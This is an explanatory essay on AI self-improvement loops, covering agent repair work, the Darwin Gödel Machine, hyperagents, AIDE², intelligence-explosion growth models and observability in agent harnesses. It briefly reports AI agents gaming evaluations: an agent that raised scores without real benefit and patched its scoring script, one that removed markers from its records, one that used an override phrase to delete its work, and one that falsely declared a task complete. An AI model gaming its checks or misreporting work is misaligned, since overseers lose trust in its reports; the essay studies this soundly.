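Companies now use agents to repair much larger systems. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that its model Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026. They reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models, by a factor of one thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened, so the estimate doesn't mean that the company saved four years of labour. The thousandfold reduction also covers only the errors that the fixes targeted, so it wouldn't reflect any new faults elsewhere.

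In another case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days of work. The instructions were vague, but the crashes were unmistakable, so Claude could use them to test each guess.

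Anthropic also sets each new model a fixed optimisation task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* reports a speed-up of 69.61 times for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, on a task of this kind.

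Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't represent the gain in real training runs. Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative, because they all start from the same code. In that respect the task resembles the same-start comparison of improvers. As in Karpathy's experiment, though, even a very large speed-up leaves the agent unchanged.

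### Where repair stops

Improvement slows as the easy faults run out. In the restricted run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the original agent made every edit, gains tapered off quickly after the early rounds. Robeyns and colleagues found little improvement when they tried their loop on competition mathematics and hard science questions. One of the underlying models, o3-mini, already scored 87% and 79% on these, respectively, by itself, and the agent often passed the questions on to it. They suspect that some of the reasoning steps the loop added interrupted the model's own reasoning. They also had trouble getting the agent to think of new kinds of improvement, because its first ideas strongly influenced later ones.

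Regressions can stop progress even when every round repairs something. Suppose, with invented figures, that each accepted edit repairs 5% of the tasks an agent currently fails and breaks 1% of those it currently passes. If $f$ is the share of tasks it fails, the share after the next edit is

$$f' = f - 0.05f + 0.01(1-f)$$

At a failure rate of 60%, an edit repairs 3% of all tasks and breaks 0.4%, so the agent improves quickly. As the failure rate falls, each edit repairs fewer tasks and breaks more. At $f = 0.01/0.06$, or about 17%, the agent breaks as many tasks as it fixes, and the failure rate stops falling. If better regression tests caught half the breakages before the firm accepted an edit, the failure rate would settle at about 9%. Doubling the repair rate instead would give the same result in this example.

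A test suite can also accept a wrong repair. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 fixes written by AI agents, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. That estimate allows for the maintainers' strictness, as they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. They rejected some fixes for poor style, but others for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code.

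The agents had one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower today. But the weakness in the tests doesn't depend on the model. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark left out test files that the original human fix hadn't modified, which inflated scores. It also introduced PatchDiff, a tool that writes new tests to expose differences in behaviour between an agent's fix and the correct one. In a self-improvement loop, a wrong repair that passes the tests becomes part of the version the next round starts from.

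Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models couldn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used another name. An improver that relies on such a test will discard good repairs, or keep edits that help it guess requirements that the description leaves out.

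### Whether small repairs add up

Repair could still have large effects despite these limits. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, an improver that never got better could still do much of the work needed to advance AI. Turchin's argument that gains from different kinds of change may multiply also suggests that repair could have large effects.

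The arithmetic depends on whether the gains multiply. Successive speed-ups of the same program can often multiply. About 42 improvements of 10% each would make a program 52 times faster, although Claude may have reached that figure another way. The steps in Karpathy's experiment were much smaller, averaging about half a percent each on the larger model. Repairs to separate faults usually add instead of multiplying, and an agent that already passes 95% of a benchmark's tasks can gain at most five percentage points on it.

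A long series of repairs also needs a steady supply of known failures. Scaling up a model reveals some, because a crashed training job is hard to miss. Other failures, such as a username that ends in a line break, don't cause a crash and are easier to miss.

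## Improving the improver: conditions and tests so far

An improver that never changes gains less each round as the easy faults run out. If the improver itself gets better, it can offset this decline by finding repairs that earlier versions missed. This requires that the improver be modifiable, that an evaluator can tell when a successor is better, and that later versions inherit the gains. Each gain must also increase the improver's ability by more than the remaining problems increase in difficulty.

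### Where the loop can break

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns a failure record into a feature request, and no agent could edit it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) argues that a fixed step like this keeps a system within limits set by its designers. The Darwin Gödel Machine could still get better at improving itself because its tasks and its edits to itself were both coding. In the paper's example, an agent that practised writing poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its own code.

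An evaluator can't show much improvement once nearly everything passes. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* reports this problem in trials before its main experiments. A language model controlling a simulated robot arm completed 47 of 51 tasks with its starting harness. The model was therefore limited to 14 requests per task, where a request is one turn of deciding what to do, and it then completed only 30. The limit also changed what counted as better, and the agent mainly learned to fit the same movements into fewer requests.

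Improvements to a harness can also fail to carry over to another model. Using a harness learned with a DeepSeek model, Qwen passed 13 of 99 test episodes, compared with 21 using the original harness. Qwen followed a learned rule about lowering the gripper in one movement but miscalculated the height. By contrast, the best harness from the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its advantage when run with a newer Claude model.

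### Proof and testing

In theory, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids all three problems. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites. Its program contains formal statements, or axioms, about its hardware, surroundings, code and the reward it should maximise, and it searches systematically for proofs from these axioms. As Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, it accepts a rewrite only if it can prove that making the change yields higher expected utility than not making it. This is hard to prove because a machine that declines one rewrite can keep searching and may find a better one, so the proof must show that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.

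The guarantee depends on the axioms being accurate, and the machine must skip any useful rewrite that it can't prove useful. Such proofs aren't feasible for today's agents. Proving that the sentence about date formats would help the invoice agent would require axioms describing suppliers' files and how billions of weights respond to a sentence.

The tests that practical systems use instead sometimes accept changes that bring no improvement. In the robot study, the same task run twice under identical conditions gave different outcomes about a quarter of the time. The procedure kept a new harness if it passed at least three more validation episodes than the old one and was no less safe. The researchers estimate that a harness with no real advantage would clear that margin about 28% of the time. Because an accepted change becomes the next starting point, Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single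 noisy comparison can derail the rest of a search. A stricter rule would accept fewer useless changes but also reject more small, real improvements.

### When growth accelerates

Whether gains outpace rising difficulty is a question of arithmetic. Let $A$ be the capability of AI software and $R$ the research effort that goes into improving it. A simple model of research is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\varphi}R^{\lambda}$$

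where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\varphi$ describes how past progress affects further progress, and a low value means that new ideas quickly become harder to find. The exponent $\lambda$ is normally below 1, because doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output when some of them duplicate each other's work.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort is proportional to capability, or $R = kA$. Substituting this and dividing by $A$ gives the proportional growth rate:

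$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,k^{\lambda}A^{\varphi+\lambda-1}$$

The growth rate rises with $A$ only when $\varphi + \lambda$ exceeds 1. When the sum is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When it is below 1, capability keeps growing, but each doubling takes $2^{1-\varphi-\lambda}$ times as long as the last. The table shows two illustrative cases in which the first doubling takes one year.

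| | λ = 0.6, φ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| φ + λ | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 15% longer | 7% shorter |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3.5 years | 6.4 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | 20 years | 7.5 years |

In the right-hand column, the doubling times shorten so quickly that the equation reaches infinity after about 15 years. *From AGI to ASI* calls this hyperbolic growth and notes that in finite systems, friction typically slows such growth long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve.

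The calculation assumes that $\varphi$, $\lambda$ and the stock of computers never change, that AI systems need no help from people, and that every improvement takes effect at once. If people still had to do some essential part of the work at their own pace, effort would not grow in proportion to $A$. If the stock of computers grew, progress would be faster in both columns.

### Forethought's estimates

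The research organisation Forethought has tried to establish which side of the threshold AI research is on. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use $r$ for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the notation above, $r = \lambda/(1-\varphi)$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $\varphi + \lambda$ does. The two columns of the table correspond to $r = 0.75$ and $r = 1.2$.

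They illustrate the threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same computers to run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, those doublings take three months and then four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, later doublings are faster still, and progress runs away within eight months.

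To estimate the real value, Eth and Davidson compare past gains in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in the number of people working on them. For image recognition, an analysis by Epoch AI gives a median of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. After allowing for kinds of progress that these figures miss, they suggest a value between 1 and 4. Because the stock of computers would no longer be growing, they then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold. They put the chance of an accelerating process at 30% to 60%, if AI fully automates AI research, hardware stays constant and society does not intervene.

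The adjustment for constant hardware is a rough judgement, and a lot depends on it. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that over the past decade computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and spending on it by a factor of about 2.5. Researchers were therefore finding better algorithms while their computing power nearly quadrupled every year. If most of their discoveries came from the extra experiments this allowed, progress could slow sharply without them. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments require less computing power, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson concede that researchers may have been picking the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and that researchers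 with a fixed stock of computers would not reach new scales.

A process below the threshold can still be fast for a while. If $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, although each doubling would take about 35% longer than the one before.

### Adding delay

The simple equation ignores the months it takes to train a new model. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an acceleration more than prevent it, since some efficiency gains could go into shorter training runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before it, any number of runs would fit into 20 months.

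*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* builds the delay into its model. It borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the number of people each patient infects:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the amount by which a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the share of that potential that survives evaluation, integration and training to reach the successor, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the reproduction number is above 1, each small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. With constant exponents and no losses ($\chi = 1$), $a$ equals $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ equals $1-\varphi$, so the reproduction number is the same ratio as before, 0.75 or 1.2.

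Delay limits the speed of self-amplification without changing its threshold. An extra gain in capability can multiply by at most the reproduction number, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$, in each cycle, however much research a laboratory does. If $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 1.2 and there are two cycles a year, the gain can grow by at most 44% a year. To make it grow faster, the laboratory would have to shorten the cycle or raise $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$. More computing power may speed up progress without doing either, so rapid progress alone isn't evidence of self-amplification.

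Without feedback from AI to AI research, the paper's model reaches human-level AI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Weak feedback that never crosses the threshold brings superintelligence forward to year 74. The strongest feedback cuts the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence from 72 years to less than half a year. The reproduction number then falls below 1 as the available discoveries run out, unless a new approach to AI opens up more of them. The paper uses values of $a$, $\chi$ and $\sigma$ chosen to show different behaviours. Nobody has measured these parameters, so the results are not forecasts.

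Laboratories also learn from each other. If two of them each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains a further 0.4 from the other's advances, the pair has a combined reproduction number of 1.1. Together they cross the threshold, although neither would alone.

### Hyperagents: an improver that edits itself

None of these models shows whether an existing system can improve its own improver. Zhang and colleagues at Meta and several universities tested this by giving the Darwin Gödel Machine an editable improver. In their version, each agent is a "hyperagent", a single program in which a task agent does the work and a meta agent rewrites the program, including itself. The underlying language model stays frozen. In the main experiments, people set the scoring and the rule for choosing which version to modify next, and the system cannot change either.

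One task was to predict whether machine learning conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. Another was to write the reward function, the scoring rule used in training, for a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised writing reward functions for walking forward, then were tested on writing one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. Each method had five runs of 100 iterations, and the table gives median test scores.

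| Version of the system | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| The original meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Keeps only the latest version | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the differences, because the starting agent's answers were not in the format that the scoring program required. Part of the gain therefore came from learning the format. The last row is more informative because it shows the fixed improver after people had adapted it to the new tasks. Its results were not significantly different from those of the hyperagents. On coding, the task the Darwin Gödel Machine was designed for, hyperagents did no better than the original, with 26.7% against 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The main benefit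 in these tests was that the system adapted itself to new tasks, which otherwise took an engineer.

The team also tested the improvers themselves. They took hyperagents developed on paper review and robot rewards, froze their meta agents, and gave each 50 iterations to produce a grader for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent had a median gain of zero, while the transferred ones made large gains. A further test showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent and very little from the task agent that came with it. The transferred meta agents had learned, among other things, to keep a memory between rounds and track the performance of earlier versions, which are useful skills in almost any field.

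This is some of the best evidence so far that improvements to an improver can carry over to new work. But the starting grader again scored zero because of its output format, so some of the advantage may come from using a format that can score at all. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

Weco AI, a company that builds AI research agents, ran a similar test on such an agent. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measurable goal, such as training a more accurate model, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. The budget covers both model use and experiments, so an agent can't score higher by spending more. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code. It keeps a rewrite only if the average score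 improves on data that the inner agent never sees.

In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. On four outside benchmarks not used in the selection, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' version. Much of the change was in how the agent used its budget. The first agent always built on its best attempt and reread its whole history at every step. The final one switched between several strategies and worked from short summaries, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks.

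The final agent also cheated less. On a separate set of 38 tests in writing fast code for graphics processors, it raised its measured score without a matching real benefit in 32% of cases, down from 55%. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites were responsible. The final agent's code also included a patch for a scoring script that crashed on every test whenever a single test failed. The patch was useful, but it also means the agent's code could affect how the script scored it.

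Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next step edits. But the improver, the outer agent, remained the engineers' version throughout, so the seven rewrites were weak self-improvement by the definitions used here. The agent under revision does the same kind of work as the improver, though, so the researchers could put it in the improver's place.

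The team calls this the ignition test. Three 50-step runs used the agent from step 47 as the improver, and three used the engineers' agent. All six started from the step-47 agent's code. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The runs with the step-47 agent reached their final level after about 20 steps, and those with the engineers' agent after about 40. If this difference held up, the step-47 agent would count as the better improver. With three runs on each side and wide variation between runs, the team considers the result inconclusive and says that settling it would be prohibitively expensive. Both sides also finished close to the original run's 0.778, so the tasks may have left little room for a difference in final grades.

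### A robot agent that revised its method

The robot-agent study of November 2026 set its success criteria before running its final comparison. The agent moves objects on a table, and the only part of itself it can change is the text its model reads. A second model studies failed episodes and proposes new rules and facts, and each fact must cite a measurement the robot made. A proposal must pass fixed checks and validation tests to be kept.

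This loop improved results on tests that used sequences of actions absent from its training tasks. The starting harness passed 42 of 99 test episodes, while the improved harnesses from five runs passed 60 to 84. With a simpler procedure that kept every proposed lesson, the number passed fell to 24, and the lessons had begun to refer to particular training tasks.

The researchers then let the system rewrite the method text, which tells the second model how to analyse failures and write rules. On the first attempt, the rewrites filled up with operating instructions for this particular arm, and none did better than the original. The researchers added a check that the method must suit any robot, and the system then adopted one revision. For the final comparison, they ran the original and revised methods three times each from the same starting harness, with the same limits. These are the episodes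 passed, out of 99, on one of the two test sets:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 42 | 82 | 42 |
| Revised method | 79 | 84 | 66 |

The revised method looks more reliable. All three of its runs produced a better harness, while two of the original method's three runs kept the starting one. The original's third run did find an improvement, and it did about as well as the revised method. If the method made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 15% of the time on the first test set and 10% of the time on the second. Three runs of each method could hardly have settled the question, because even if every revised run had beaten every original run, chance would produce that result one time in 20.

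The revised method also failed the safety criterion. Its harnesses made the gripper touch the table in two test episodes, while the original method's harnesses never did. The study therefore claims no verified recursive gain. The rear of one finger, which sits 12 millimetres below the tip, touched the table. The robot's tools report only the tip's position, so the agent had no measurement from which it could have learned to keep the finger clear.

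### The case for friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that such gains will build up into an explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

One of Lambert's reasons is that agents do well when they have one number to improve, as in Karpathy's experiment, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge in refining a model after its initial training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other things. AIDE² is a partial answer, because some of its largest gains came on a weather-forecasting task unlike anything used to select the agents. AI systems have also gone well beyond tuning. *From AGI to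 ASI* mentions AI runs that constructed a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. But forecasts can be scored and proofs can be checked, so neither result shows that agents can balance goals that conflict or are hard to measure.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running many agents at once, partly because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If 90% of a project can be divided among agents and the rest has to happen in sequence, ten agents speed it up 5.3 times, a thousand speed it up 9.9 times, and no number of agents can speed it up ten times. Copies of similar models also tend to have similar ideas, and few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day to give them. These limits imply a low $\lambda$ in the growth equation. With $\varphi$ at 0.5, growth stops accelerating once $\lambda$ is 0.5 or less. Eth and Davidson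 expect AI researchers to waste less effort than people do when working in parallel, because a system can copy itself after forming a plan and the copies can share what they know. Little direct evidence supports either view.

People also decide which projects receive expensive computing power, which Lambert considers a minor but permanent friction. In the criticality model, a smaller research budget slows progress without changing whether that progress amplifies itself. Slow approval of finished improvements does more damage because it lengthens the cycle, and $\chi$ falls if some improvements are never approved.

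Lambert thinks that automated research will make the industry very good at refining current methods but won't produce the new approaches that further leaps would need. *From AGI to ASI* attributes past gains in algorithmic efficiency mostly to many small changes that add up, and agents can already do that kind of work. This suggests that progress will continue for a time. In the criticality model, however, refining any one approach eventually stops producing gains, so Lambert's question becomes how much further the current approach can be improved.

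### Loops that people fixed

A different objection is that people still control part of the improvement process. Zhang and colleagues call a system's changes to its own way of improving "metacognitive", and point out that most existing systems can't make them because people designed the improver and fixed it in place. Adding a second improver to revise the first doesn't help, since the second is then the fixed part. Their solution is a program that can edit all of itself, but in their main experiments people still controlled the scoring and the choice of parent programs. Weco also fixed the outer agent and the acceptance rule, and the robot researchers wrote the check that kept their system's revisions on course.

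Eth and Davidson assume that AI systems do all of AI research, which would include redesigning improvement loops, so the case for acceleration doesn't depend on a program that edits itself unaided. Until AI systems can do this work, a laboratory's staff can redesign the loops, as Zhang's team did when they adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand. The improver then gets better only as fast as people can work on it, and in the growth equation their share of the work does not scale with $A$.

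Letting a system edit its evaluator as well would be risky, because the system could raise its scores every round by weakening the check. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers from its records raised its score this way.

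## What observability means, and an experiment built on it

Even a tamper-proof evaluator detects only the faults that affect the score it gives. Finding other faults depends on observability, which has an exact definition in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems.

### Kalman's condition

The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced observability around 1960. A system's state is the set of numbers that determines what it does next, and its sensors report some of those numbers or combinations of them. The system is observable if someone who knows its equations can work out the state from a limited run of readings. In the simplest case, the equations are linear:

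$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is a list of $n$ numbers, the matrix $A$ turns the state at one step into the state at the next, and the matrix $C$ turns the state into the reading $y(t)$. The first $n$ readings are $Cx(0)$, $CAx(0)$ and so on up to $CA^{n-1}x(0)$. Stacking the matrices in front of $x(0)$ gives

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

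The system is observable exactly when $\mathcal{O}$ has rank $n$, meaning that the readings supply $n$ independent equations for the $n$ unknown numbers. If the rank is lower, some different starting states produce identical readings no matter how many we take.

Detectability is a weaker condition that allows part of the state to stay hidden, as long as that part decays to zero on its own. An engineer who ignores the hidden part will be wrong about the state at first, but the error will shrink towards zero.

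A system with two numbers in its state can fail both conditions:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The first number halves at every step, the second grows by 10%, and the sensor reads only the first. The second row of $\mathcal{O}$ is half the first row, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. After 50 steps the second number, hidden from the sensor, is about 117 times its original size ($1.1^{50}$), while the reading has fallen almost to zero. An engineer watching the sensor would think the system had settled down. If the hidden number shrank by 10% per step instead, only about 0.5% of it would remain after 50 steps, and the system would be detectable, though still not observable.

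A different sensor solves the problem. With $C = [1\ \ 1]$, which reads the sum of the two numbers, the rank is 2 and two readings are enough to calculate the hidden number:

$$x_2(0) = \frac{y(1) - 0.5\,y(0)}{0.6}$$

The system behaves as before, and only the reading has changed. But rank does not reflect measurement error. If the sensor picked up the second number at a thousandth of its strength, the rank would still be 2, but the formula would divide by 0.0006, so an error of 0.001 in the second reading would shift the estimate by more than 1.6.

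The example shows only that a reading can look better at every step while something it doesn't cover gets worse. It is not a model of AI systems, because they aren't linear and nobody has equations of this kind for them.

### What software engineers mean by it

Software engineers use the word more loosely. They call a system observable if they can answer new questions about it from data it has already recorded, without adding code and waiting for the problem to happen again.

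Suppose the customer's complaint about the invoice agent leads the firm to ask how many other British due dates the agent has misread. Of the 365 dates in a year, 221 have a day above 12 and would have caused an error. Another 12, such as 5 May (05/05), read the same in either format. The remaining 132 would have produced a wrong but valid date. To find the affected invoices, the firm needs the original text of each date and the date the agent took it to mean. It can't find them if the harness kept only a count of the reminders it sent.

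Monitoring, by contrast, checks for conditions that someone chose in advance, such as more than 1% of reminders failing to send. A benchmark also covers only what its designers chose to test. Interpretability is research into what the numbers inside a model represent. It can provide new readings, as an extra sensor would, but an agent built on a well-understood model can still be hard to observe if its harness discards the results of tool calls.

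An AI system can expose several kinds of evidence, and each has gaps.

| Evidence | In the date example | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The reminder and its date | How the agent arrived at the date |
| Actions | Tool calls, with their inputs and results | Any field the harness doesn't log |
| Written reasoning | A remark that payment is due on 4 March | Assumptions the model doesn't write down |
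| Internal activations | The numbers the model computes while reading 03/04/2026 | What those numbers mean |
| Edit history | The edit that added the date reader | Faults present from the start |

A firm that rents a model from another company usually can't see the model's activations. The firm controls the harness, but the harness often records too little. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied about 57,780 development records from 30 popular open-source agents and divided the harness into seven layers. Observability was among the three layers with the most flaws, and 29 of the 30 projects had flaws in those layers. Typically, the traces lacked the details needed to connect a result with the request, tool call or change that produced it.

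In one of their examples, an agent has to request a $54 payment through an app. The app's documentation lists the recipient's email address as required, but the agent leaves it out. The harness hides the resulting error and treats the step as a success, so the agent declares the task complete although no payment request exists. HarnessFix, Chen and colleagues' repair system, responds by logging the app's errors and requiring evidence that the payment request exists before the agent can finish.

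### A repair that begins with a log entry

Sometimes an agent has to improve its logs before it can repair a fault. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2026) describes an agent that searches for scientific papers published between two dates. Its searches keep failing, and the agent finds that its logs omit the details of its requests, so it edits the logging code to include them. The next search also fails, but the log now contains a date in a format that the search tool doesn't accept. One round later, the agent corrects the code that prepares the dates.

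In the notation above, the logging edit changes $C$ and the date repair changes $A$. The logging edit doesn't raise the task score, because the search still fails. Zhou and colleagues point out that Ecdysis, an existing self-improvement system, keeps a new harness only if its overall training score beats the current one. This rule would reject the logging edit, and the agent would lose the evidence it needed for the repair. Nobody has run this illustration as an experiment, but the rejection follows directly from the rule.

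Zhou and colleagues suggest giving edits credit for helping with later repairs. That credit would come at least one round after the edit, and several edits might deserve it. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) describes a method that could avoid some of the delay. Its agent can change logging rules, and for each failure it can't explain, it notes what further records it needs. Before testing an edit, the agent also writes down the conditions for accepting it. For a logging edit, the condition could be that the log contains the request details of the next failed search, which can be checked in a single run.

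Studying the old log for longer would not have been a substitute. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, prove this for a simplified case in which a failure has two possible causes, each needing a different repair. Let $\lambda$ be the probability of the first cause before anyone looks at the evidence. Let $\beta_0$ measure how similar the evidence would look under the two causes, from 0 if it always reveals the cause to 1 if it looks the same either way. An improver that only rereads this evidence will choose the wrong repair with probability at least

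$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\beta_0^2$$

however cleverly it reads. Suppose that a bad date always produces the message "request failed", while a network timeout produces that message 64% of the time and "timed out" otherwise. Then $\beta_0 = \sqrt{1 \times 0.64} = 0.8$. If the two causes are equally common, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least 16%. The best strategy available, blaming the date whenever the message is "request failed", is actually wrong 32% of the time.

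New checks can reduce the error. If check $j$ has a similarity of at most $\rho_j$ on the same scale, an improver that uses all the evidence perfectly will be wrong with probability at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta_0\,\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_n$$

Three checks, each with a similarity of 0.5, would lower this limit to 5%. A check could replay the failed request, or rerun it with one step changed to see whether the failure disappears.

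### Agentic Harness Engineering

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that automatic harness repair suffers mainly from a lack of observability, and that the agents making the edits are already capable enough. The paper's experiment, from April 2026, built an improvement loop around better records, using a system that provides three kinds of observability.

For component observability, each part of the harness has its own files. The parts are the standing instructions, tool descriptions, tool code, skills, helper agents, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model's steps and can inspect or block an action). Every edit is a separate entry in version control, so the system can undo one without affecting the others.

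Experience observability concerns the traces, which run to millions of words and word fragments. An agent called the Agent Debugger reads them and writes a report on each task, explaining why the attempts failed or succeeded. It then condenses the reports into an overview. The original traces remain available for checking.

Decision observability concerns the reasons for edits. Each edit comes with a written entry giving the evidence for it, the suspected cause of the failure, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. The next round's results test these forecasts.

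A round starts with a coding agent attempting each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 twice. The benchmark tests work done by typing commands into a terminal. The system compares the results with the forecasts from the previous round and reverses edits that didn't work. The Agent Debugger then writes its reports, and a third agent, the Evolve Agent, reads them, edits the harness and records new forecasts. The Evolve Agent can't change the tests, the program that records traces or the model's settings. All three agents use the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and people fixed the loop in advance, so this is weak self-improvement.

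One task asks for a program that turns a description of a scene into an image. In the fourth round, both attempts produced a correct image and then deleted it while tidying up. The Evolve Agent added a rule against this to the instructions. It also added a guard to the tool that runs commands. The guard records the files involved in a successful final check and blocks any command that would delete them. Both attempts passed in the next round.

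The coding agent could override the guard by adding a set phrase to a command. In round seven, the agent set up a working website, used the phrase to delete the page "for grading", and failed the test. The overall score had dropped from 75.8% to 73.0%. The Evolve Agent then removed the override for such deletions, and the next round had the best score of the run.

Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex harness, which people designed, scored 71.9%. Two other automatic methods that started from the same simple harness scored 68.9% and 72.3%. The improvement amounts to 13 more successes in 178 attempts, two at each task. The researchers ran the loop once, kept the best version and scored it on the tasks they had used to improve it, so part of the gain could be luck or adaptation to those tasks.

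They also tested the finished harness with other models and on another benchmark, without further edits:

| Benchmark and model | Starting harness | Final harness |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 77.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 75.6% |

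The edits also improved results with other companies' models, which suggests that they don't only help GPT-5.4. But those tests used the same 89 tasks. On the new tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the final harness solved only about two more of the 500 problems than the starting one. The clearest benefit there was that the model processed 12% less text.

### Forecasting fixes and regressions

Lin and colleagues used the written forecasts to measure how well the Evolve Agent predicted the effects of its own edits. Precision is the share of forecasts that came true, and recall is the share of actual changes that the agent had forecast. The figures are averages over nine rounds, with results for random guessing in brackets.

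| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks an edit would fix | 33.7% (6.5%) | 51.4% (10.6%) |
| Tasks an edit would break | 11.8% (5.6%) | 11.1% (5.4%) |

The agent was about five times better than chance at predicting fixes but only about twice as good as chance at predicting regressions. It predicted 43 regressions, of which five occurred, and missed 40 others that occurred. This is likely because the agent designs its edits around the traces of what went wrong in failed tasks and has little reason to study the passing tasks, where regressions happen.

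Chance accounts for some of the missed forecasts. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues found that half of all changes in validation results disappeared when they reran the tests. But forecasts of fixes faced the same problem and still did much better.

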